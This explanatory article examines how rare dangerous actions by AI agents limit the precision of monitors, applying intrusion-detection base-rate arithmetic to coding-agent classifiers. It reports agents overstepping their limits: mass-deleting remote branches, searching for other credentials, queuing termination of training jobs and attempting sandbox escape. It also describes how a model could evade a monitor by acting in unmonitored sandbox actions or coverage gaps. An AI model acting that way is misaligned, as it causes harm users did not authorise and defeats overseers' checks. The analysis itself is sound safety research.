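# Base-rate limits on monitoring AI agents for rare dangerous actions

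## What does a monitor do, and what does it mean for an alarm to be right?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads what an agent does and flags whatever looks dangerous. Almost everything agents do is harmless, and if dangerous actions are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the monitor seldom makes a mistake. Computer security researchers showed this for detecting break-ins in 1999, and doctors already knew of the same problem from screening for rare diseases.

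### Agents, actions and trajectories

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, gives an example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on code. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote ones are stored on a server that colleagues may also use. The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion was irreversible.

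An action is one step an agent takes in the world, usually a call to a tool such as the command line. Listing the branches was one action and deleting them was another. The sequence of actions in one run or session is a trajectory, and the written record of it is a transcript. Most transcripts contain many actions, as Anthropic noted in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, so it matters whether a monitor judges single actions or whole trajectories. If a session of 200 actions includes one bad deletion, only 0.5% of the actions are dangerous, but the whole trajectory counts as dangerous.

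A dangerous action is one that causes or risks serious harm that the agent's user or operator did not authorise. The same command would have been routine if the user had named those remote branches and asked for their deletion. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded sessions on two separate scales, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file rated 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Someone has to choose where "serious" begins on such a scale, and the number of actions that count as dangerous depends on that choice.

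### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's auto-mode post lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It gives the most examples of overeager help, in which the agent works on the user's problem but goes past what the user would approve. In one case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A transcript like this contains no hostile reasoning for a monitor to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about how far the damage will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that redirect the agent when it reads them. Lastly, the model may be misaligned, which in the standard case means that it pursues a goal of its own.

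*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor at Google that analysed a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not adversarial intent. This is useful evidence about what a monitor flags, but weaker evidence about how common each kind of event is, because an agent that was hiding something would presumably be harder to flag. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

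Anthropic wrote in its auto-mode post that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. Misalignment has since become harder to distinguish from overeagerness. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on security incidents involving its Claude models and found two recurring alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither involves a secret goal of the model's own, and recklessness looks a lot like overeager help with higher stakes.

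A monitor that judges actions doesn't need to determine why the agent took them, since deleting the wrong database does the same damage whatever the cause. But the cause affects how easy the action is to detect, so a monitor that does well on clumsy mistakes may do badly on concealed attacks.

### Blocking and offline monitors

A blocking monitor decides whether to allow an action before it runs. Auto mode in Claude Code works this way, and since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have terminated training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

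An offline monitor reads transcripts after the actions have run. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use such monitors on the agents they use internally. The monitor flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers examine it and decide how to respond. Some companies also run monitors that can block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It also describes offline monitoring of most of the company's other internal agent use.

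Shah and Flynn think a delayed review is enough for low-risk, reversible actions, because somebody can still repair the damage. They want the monitor to block particularly high-risk actions, such as a major cyberattack, before execution.

The choice also changes the effect of an error. A blocking monitor that flags a harmless action interrupts legitimate work, and the agent has to find another route or ask the user. If an offline monitor flags the same action, the work is already done, and the false alarm takes up the time of whoever reads it. Even a correct offline flag arrives after the action, which is acceptable if the agent deleted a scratch file but of little help if it leaked a secret.

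### The four outcomes

Whenever it runs, a monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict on an action can produce four outcomes.

| | The action is dangerous | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | True positive | False positive |
| The monitor lets it pass | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, so it is calculated only from the left-hand column. It is also called the true-positive rate, the detection rate or, in medicine, sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, so it is calculated only from the right-hand column. Medical writers usually quote its complement, specificity, which is 98% when the false-positive rate is 2%.

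Precision is the share of flags that are correct, calculated from the top row. Anyone looking at an alarm wants to know this number because it is the probability that the alarm is real. The base rate, written $\pi$, is the share of all monitored actions that are dangerous.

A developer can estimate recall by running the monitor on actions known to be dangerous, and the false-positive rate by running it on actions known to be harmless. Neither test requires knowing how common dangerous actions are in real use. Estimating precision, the share of alarms that are right, does require this, because the frequency of dangerous actions affects how many alarms are true and how many are false. So a developer can accurately measure excellent recall and an excellent false-positive rate and still not know whether a typical alarm is likely to be right.

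Recall is also measured only on the actions that the monitor reads. Coverage is the share of agent activity that it reads. If a monitor has 80% coverage and 90% recall, it catches 72% of all dangerous actions, provided they are equally common in the activity it doesn't read. Anthropic's April report treats gaps in the company's coverage roughly as a fixed reduction in recall, on the grounds that its model probably would not exploit them. If an agent knew where the gaps were and used them, the monitor would catch a smaller share of dangerous actions.

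### Moving the threshold

Many monitors score how suspicious each action looks and flag actions whose score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers recall. Useful thresholds lie between two extremes described in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on detecting computer break-ins. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate, while one that flags nothing has 0% for both.

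In an invented example, a monitor scores 100 dangerous actions and 100,000 harmless ones. At a low threshold, it flags 95 of the dangerous actions and 5,000 of the harmless ones. At a high threshold, it flags 70 of the dangerous actions and 100 of the harmless ones. The high threshold misses 30 dangerous actions instead of 5, but its precision is about 41% (70 of 170 flags) instead of less than 2% (95 of 5,095). Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed action does and who has to deal with the flags.

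A monitor built from a language model may give only a yes or a no, rather than a score. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust, but changing the monitor's instructions can still make it flag more or fewer actions. Anthropic told one stage of its auto-mode classifier to "err on the side of blocking," and accepted more false positives in exchange for fewer misses.

### Bayes' rule by counting

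Bayes' rule connects precision to the base rate, and we can derive it by counting cases. In a medical example from Axelsson, a test comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. How likely is a patient who tests positive to have it?

Take a million people. The disease affects 100 of them, and the test comes out positive for 99 of those. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly comes out positive for 1% of them, which is 9,999 people. That makes 10,098 positive results, of which 99 are correct:

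$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The test is wrong for 1% of the ill and 1% of the healthy, but there are so many more healthy people that it misses only one ill person while wrongly flagging nearly ten thousand healthy ones.

The same count works for any detector. Let $N$ be the number of items, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. There are $N\pi$ dangerous items, and the detector flags $N\pi r$ of them. There are $N(1-\pi)$ harmless items, and it flags $N(1-\pi)f$ of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and $N$ cancels:

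$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is Bayes' rule. A second form is easier to use in one's head. Instead of dividing the correct flags by all flags, divide them by the false ones. The result is the odds that a flag is correct:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}}_{\text{odds after a flag}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r}{f}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

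A flag multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. In the medical example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%, as calculated earlier.

This form makes it easier to see that the test provides a lot of evidence, since a positive result makes the disease about a hundred times more likely than it was before. But the odds of disease were only 1 to 9,999 before the test, so the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9,999 for a positive result to be more likely right than wrong. A detector that flagged items at random would have equal recall and false-positive rate, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and its flags would not change the odds.

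The odds form also separates the likelihood ratio, which is a property of the detector, from the prior odds, which depend on where the detector is used. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an illustration from Germany's public health institute about rapid coronavirus tests. The test has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its likelihood ratio is 40 wherever it is used. But the share of positive results that are correct rises from 2% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected to 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

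### Why the answer feels wrong

Most people given the medical problem guess far too high. One reason is that they confuse the chance of a positive result in someone who is ill (99%) with the chance of illness in someone with a positive result (1%). Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. A closely related error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight, or none, to how rare the disease is. Someone who makes the same mistake about a monitor hears "it catches 99% of dangerous actions" and concludes that 99% of its alarms are real.

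Training does not reliably correct this. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong. On a score that weighted each answer by the respondent's confidence, physicians did not do significantly better than students, though specialists and senior physicians scored higher than residents. Physicians and students both averaged below zero, meaning that confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones.

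The wording of the problem makes a large difference to how well people solve it. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* recounts an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced physicians information as percentages and asked how likely a person with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%, and the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the same information as counts of people, and 16 answered correctly.

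## Why are false alarms the limit in intrusion detection?

An intrusion detection system is a program that reads a network's logs or traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In a 1999 paper, expanded for a journal in 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that such a system's usefulness depends mainly on how rarely it flags harmless activity, and much less on how many attacks it catches. He thought people in the field believed the opposite. He reached his conclusion by applying Bayes' rule to a few assumptions about one small office, and those assumptions are the debatable part of his argument.

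### A small office with one security officer

Axelsson imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With logging switched on, the machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, an audit record being a log entry for one operation. He supposed that attackers try to break in once or twice a day. From his earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs, he estimated that each attempt touches 10 records. Taking two attempts a day, the base rate is

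$$\pi = \frac{2 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 2 in 100,000. Axelsson then treated each block of 10 records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

His last premise is that the office has a single security officer, who probably has other duties and can react to only a few alarms, especially if about half of them are false.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day. If it also catches both of the day's intrusions, two alarms in three are real. The table gives this case and four others. Axelsson reported the 66%, 58% and 2% figures, and the two 17% rows come from the same formula.

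| Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Reducing recall by almost a third lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate reduces it to almost zero. The odds that an alarm is real are roughly $2 \times 10^{-5} \times r/f$, so dividing recall by ten lowers them as much as multiplying the false-positive rate by ten, as the two 17% rows show. But the false-positive rate can vary much more than recall. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so if a detector already catches 70% of intrusions, raising its recall can improve the odds by a factor of 1.4 at most. False-positive rates vary between detectors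 by factors of hundreds or thousands. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate has to be below about 1 in 50,000 before most alarms are real.

Axelsson thought low precision would teach the officer to ignore alarms even where there was time to investigate every one. At 2% precision, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." His argument therefore depends on trust as well as workload, and a larger team that could manage 100 false alarms a day might still stop trusting the alarms.

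### Measures that hide the problem

Axelsson also calculated that the officer can rely almost completely on the absence of an alarm, whatever the detector's recall. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly. For the same reason, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) as a measure of intrusion detectors. Harmless events that a detector correctly ignores make up nearly all of the total.

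Other researchers have built measures that take the base rate into account. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes one called intrusion detection capability, the fraction by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion. This is an improvement, but it doesn't replace precision. In Axelsson's office, a detector with perfect recall and 100 false alarms a day would score about 58%, and one with 70% recall and a single false alarm a day would score about 60%, though the officer would presumably find them very different to work with.

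Papers use the phrase "false alarm rate" inconsistently. Erbacher found it used for the share of harmless events that a detector flags, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of attacks that the detector misses. Axelsson mostly used the first meaning but slipped into the second when he discussed the officer's patience. A 50% false alarm rate in the second sense is excellent by the field's standards, but in the first sense it means that the detector flags half of all harmless events.

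### How close did real detectors come?

Axelsson set his requirement at 70% recall with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and compared it with results from three studies. Where a study gave a range, he used the most favorable value.

Detectors came in two main kinds. A signature detector looks for patterns written down in advance, such as the traces of a known exploit. An anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual for a user or machine, so in principle it can catch new attacks. The anomaly detectors did badly. Helman and Liepins had published figures for two of them in 1993, one supposedly close to optimal, and every false-positive rate was at least ten times too high. Across the three studies, several systems had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times the target, and some of those also fell short of 70% recall. Axelsson estimated that at such rates, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms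 would be real.

Three detectors came close to the target. One was the best signature detector, which was tested in a large evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The other two were programs that Warrender and colleagues had trained on the requests software makes to the operating system.

Axelsson was wary of the good results. The DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, and US export restrictions kept him from examining the data. Recall fell sharply on attacks that were not in the training data. False-positive rates did not worsen similarly, but he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing and left the harmless traffic much the same.

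In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even detectors working from fixed rules could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions. He left that question open in the journal version a year later. He concluded that much work remained before anyone could show that detectors would meet the standard, and that "an equal amount of work remains" before anyone could prove that they would not. Designers can use the arithmetic to set a target, but they have to measure whether a given detector meets it.

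### Do people give up when half the alarms are false?

In the 1999 version, Axelsson wrote that 100 alarms, half of them false, would clearly be intolerable, but he cited no studies of how operators respond to false alarms. The journal version cited studies of people who run power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took them to suggest that a limit of 50% false alarms was, if anything, generous, since most operators would already have lost faith in a device at that level. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection.

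*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested the idea on volunteers recruited through a university. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, and decided which to escalate to a senior analyst. In one group 25 of the alarms (50%) were false, and in the other 43 (86%) were. The analysis covered 51 people.

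Both groups caught most of the real attacks, with a median of 83% in the first group and 86% in the second. The second group took about 40% longer. Its escalations were much less likely to be correct, with a median precision of 33%, compared with 80% in the first group. Layman and Roden treat this as a substantial loss of analyst performance.

The base rate affects people's precision too, and it seems to explain most of that gap. The first group's medians imply that it wrongly escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had judged exactly as well, its precision would still have been about 39%, because it had 43 false alarms and only 7 real ones. On average, both groups classified about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. So the experiment is decent evidence that false alarms slow people down, but weak evidence that an 86% share of them makes people judge worse.

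The experiment provides little evidence about whether people lose trust in an alarm system, because the sessions lasted under an hour and nobody told the participants how reliable the system was. Layman and Roden cite other experiments in which operators heard in advance that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and complied with it at roughly the matching rate. Compliance therefore seems to fall gradually with reliability rather than drop sharply at 50%. They also cite work by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the alarms were false.

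Working analysts keep using tools even when far more than 50% of the alarms are false. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alarms. One lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. If Axelsson's premise were literally true, these teams would have switched off their tools.

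The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target is some evidence for the premise too. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware, and one team passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. Target's staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the second team may have been sceptical of the tool. They also report that most operations centres avoid automated responses because false alarms have made people distrust the tools. Axelsson had this kind of failure in mind, though this is only one case and the motive is a guess.

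### What counts as an attack?

The analysts' tolerance makes more sense given what they meant by a false positive. Most of the 99% were what one of them called benign triggers, where the detector correctly matches the condition it was built to find but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run them, and each alarm wastes someone's time.

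Axelsson admitted that the base rate was subjective, and Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, dispute that attacks are rare. Attackers constantly scan the internet, trying many addresses to see which machines respond. On one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines made about 8 million such connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If every scan counts as an attack, attacks outnumber legitimate visits and high precision is easy to achieve.

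But no officer wants eight million alarms, even if they are all correct. The relevant base rate for Axelsson's purpose is the share of activity that deserves a person's attention, and that share is still small on Gates and Taylor's evidence.

The best measurements come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of network alerts from the operations centre of a US supercomputing facility, and sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

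| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

This system's precision is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites the 0.01% as a sign that the base-rate constraint still holds in modern conditions. That seems broadly right, but the 0.01% is a precision, because it is a share of alerts. Axelsson's base rate is a share of all activity, flagged or not, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

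### Ten records, one event

The 0.01% represents 1,114 correct alerts over those 20 months, but they came from only three attacks. One attack, in which someone broke into a badly configured database server and used it to scan other machines, produced 1,101 of them.

Axelsson faced the same choice when he declared 10 records to be one event, and he wrote that he had "somewhat skirted the issue." The choice matters because his target is a false-positive rate per event. Suppose a detector judged whole sessions of 1,000 records, and each intrusion fell within one session. The office would then produce 1,000 sessions a day, two of them containing intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions would mean one false alarm a day and a precision of about 66%, the same as before, even though the rate is a hundred times higher. With either unit, there are two intrusions a day to find, so there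 must be fewer than two false alarms a day for most alarms to be real. Axelsson similarly advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

Erbacher, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated how many false alarms a detector would raise if it judged every packet separately. He started with a 2011 figure for one network's incoming traffic, 2.5 terabytes a day, which is about 120 million packets an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which is good by published standards, the detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could handle 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is not a realistic forecast, since no team would investigate packets one at a time, and Erbacher grants that judging whole sessions would make the problem less severe. But it shows that a false-positive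 rate is meaningless without the unit it applies to, such as a packet or a session.

### Detectors that learn

Axelsson's argument is now taught to students. Young's *Foundations of Computer Security* uses the example of a detector that is 90% accurate on traffic of which 1% is attacks, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Researchers working on learned anomaly detectors paid the argument less attention. Gates and Taylor complain that academics treated false-positive rates above 1% as acceptable. They quote one paper that reported a recall of 88.1% with a false-positive rate of "only 4.6%." In Axelsson's example office, that detector would raise about 4,600 false alarms a day and find fewer than two intrusions. Gates and Taylor also could not tell whether another system's false-positive rates, 4% on one dataset and 14% on a second, were percentages of packets or of sessions.

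Gates and Taylor's more basic objection is that anomaly detectors find unusual activity, which is often innocent. One study traced the anomalies on a computer science department's network to a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. Better statistics would not have helped, because these events really were unusual. Gates and Taylor recommend first deciding which malicious activities matter, then asking which of their characteristics would stand out.

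According to Erbacher, false-positive rates had improved little by 2022. Most machine-learned detectors still had rates of around 1 in 100, and a rare few reached 1 in 1,000, while traffic had grown by much more than the detectors had improved. He adds that researchers often test on data with far too many attacks, 40% in one case, and seldom examine their false positives.

The gap between test and deployment can surprise even developers who know about it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands, a task similar to monitoring coding agents. Its developers got far more false positives than they expected and attributed them to the base rate. They decided against tightening the detector much further because they preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks and expected human analysts to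 sift through the results. That preference is reasonable if the analysts have time to review the extra alarms.

### How many alarms do teams receive?

There is no standard figure for how many alerts an organisation gets each day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 per organisation and close to 1,000 in the largest environments, but also notes reports of well over 10,000. Much of the spread is probably because some counts are taken before filtering and others after. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations centre where, in December 2025, software filtered thousands of raw alerts a day and still left hundreds for people to investigate. More than half of the alerts in a sample were of a kind the centre had not seen before, so investigators had no similar past cases to consult for them.

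The supercomputing facility averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until 2020. The average fell to about 25,000 after the team refined its rules and began blocking some attackers automatically, but a staff of nine still had to handle nearly 14,000 a day. In the database break-in, the first alert came at 03:44, within minutes of the compromise, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 07:11. There were almost 18,000 alerts that day, though the volume may not fully explain the delay, because it was also the middle of the night.

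Yang and colleagues consider missed attacks as worrying as false alarms. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and the team learned of them from users or other sources. Attackers who log in with a stolen password and take a few files look much like researchers connecting from abroad. Eliminating false alarms would not have revealed any of those four attacks. Axelsson's claim that false alarms are the limiting factor therefore needs qualifying. It concerns whether people can use the alarms they get, and it assumes that the detector is able to pick up the attack.

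Teams can reduce analysts' workload without giving up much detection. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined which designs of detection rule create needless work. It found that workload increased significantly with rules that match a general characteristic to try to catch more attacks, rules that fire repeatedly for the same activity, and rules that do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. An operations centre that applied the resulting design principles cut its workload while keeping its coverage of attacks.

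## How low must an agent monitor's false-positive rate be?

For at least half of a monitor's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate of dangerous actions. If the monitor misses some of those actions, the rate must be even lower. In Axelsson's office, the limit was about 1 in 50,000. A company with a large fleet of AI agents might need a rate close to 1 in a million, because its agents may take far more harmless actions for each dangerous one.

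### The required rate

By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a designer who wants a share $P$ of flags to be correct needs

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f} \;\geq\; \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Solving for $f$ gives the highest false-positive rate that meets the target:

$$f \;\leq\; r \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The last factor is the number of false flags the designer will accept for each true one. It is 1 for a precision of 50%, 9 for 10%, and 1/9 for 90%. If the agents take $N$ actions a day, the expected number of flags is

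$$\text{flags per day} = \underbrace{N\pi r}_{\text{true}} + \underbrace{N(1-\pi)f}_{\text{false}}$$

A hypothetical fleet of agents takes 10 million actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 reads every action. The first two numbers are invented, but the recall is realistic. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one test (937 of 1,053). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review, a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test.

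For half of the fleet's flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must be at most about 9 in 10 million. The monitor would then raise 18 flags a day, nine true and nine false. A designer who wanted 90% precision could allow only one false flag a day, and one who would settle for 10% could allow 81. (Whether 50% is the right target depends on what happens after a flag.)

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its auto-mode classifier on real tool calls. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 40,000 false flags a day along with the 9 true ones, so about one flag in 4,400 would be correct. Precision of 50% requires no more false flags than true ones, so the false-positive rate would have to be about 4,400 times lower.

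A 0.4% false-positive rate can still be acceptable for auto mode, where, by Anthropic's account, the agent only has to retry once after a false block. Among 10 million actions, 40,000 retries would be a minor nuisance, but that would be far too many transcripts for people to read every day.

The table gives precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 0.9.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 0.4% | False-positive rate 1 in 10,000 | False-positive rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
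|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.022% | 0.89% | 47% |

Precision is 47% whenever the false-positive rate equals the base rate. It is slightly below half because the monitor misses a tenth of the dangerous actions.

A monitor's precision can be much higher on a test set than in deployment if the test set contains a larger share of bad runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reported precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in its test data had failed. At one setting, the detector caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes. The paper calculates that precision at this setting would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed.

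The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts a team can review. If people can review 100 flags a day from the hypothetical fleet, the 9 true flags leave room for 91 false ones, which allows a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. Precision would then be 9%. These figures assume that recall stays at 0.9, but raising the threshold that far would probably lower it.

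The assumed base rate can affect the acceptable false-positive rate more than any property of the monitor does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell from an agent's early steps that it is heading for an unethical act. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of bad trajectories with at least 70% precision, assuming that 8% of trajectories are bad. The 8% figure is the approximate share of chatbot users' queries that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. Under this assumption, a monitor with 75% recall could have a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%, but none of the models tested met both thresholds. If one trajectory in a million were bad, the same monitor would need a false-positive rate of at most about 3 in 10 million.

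### Actions and trajectories

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action sounds low, but one trajectory can contain hundreds of actions. Suppose a harmless trajectory has $n$ actions and the monitor's errors on them are independent. The chance that the monitor flags at least one of them is

$$F = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and each trajectory has 200 actions, then $F$, the share of harmless trajectories flagged at least once, is 55%. Lowering $F$ to 1% would require a per-action rate of about 1 in 20,000.

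Independence between false flags is a strong assumption. Without it, the share of 200-action trajectories with at least one false flag could be from 0.4% to 80%. The low figure applies if the monitor flags either every action in a trajectory or none, and the high figure applies if it never flags the same trajectory twice.

The base rate changes with the unit too. If every trajectory has 200 actions, the hypothetical fleet runs 50,000 trajectories a day. If the 10 dangerous actions fall in 10 different trajectories, 1 trajectory in 5,000 is dangerous. For half the flagged trajectories to be dangerous, the monitor can wrongly flag at most about 1.8 in 10,000 harmless trajectories. This limit is 200 times the per-action limit but, as with Axelsson's sessions, still allows only nine false flags a day.

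Counting by trajectory can also make recall look better than it is. A dangerous trajectory in the fleet contains 199 harmless actions, and a monitor with a 0.4% false-positive rate has a 55% chance of flagging at least one of them. It will therefore often flag the trajectory even when it misses the dangerous action. Its recall per trajectory would be above 95%, though it catches only 90% of the dangerous actions.

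In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request and flags the whole trajectory if any action fails. Running on an open model, it flagged 90% of the hijacked trajectories in a prompt-injection benchmark and 17% of the harmless ones. If attackers had hijacked 2% of trajectories, fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless trajectories, and 32% of its flags would be correct at the same hijacking rate. For half of them to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.8%, roughly half of what it was. On another benchmark, however, the same version flagged 31% of the harmless trajectories.

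### Why do only 10% of Gusto's sessions contain a denial?

The business-software company Gusto uses auto mode in production. One of its teams found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a false denial must be lower. Why is that share so far below 55%?

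The main reason is probably that few actions reach the classifier. Claude Code lets an agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a classifier check. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, 26 classified actions per session would produce a denial in 10% of sessions. Gusto's sessions may also be short, since one engineer there described working in twenty-minute bursts.

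An agent monitor's denial rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use of Codex, agents took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions. If the 1% rate applied to every action in a 200-action session, 86% of sessions would be expected to contain a denial. At the 0.07% rate, 13% would, which is close to Gusto's figure, though the two products differ and the match may be partly luck.

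If the hypothetical fleet's monitor could skip actions at the same rate, it would read 720,000 a day instead of 10 million. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would raise about 2,900 false flags a day instead of 40,000, which is still about 320 for each true one. That ratio holds only if all 10 dangerous actions are among those the monitor reads. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent might act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would never check it.

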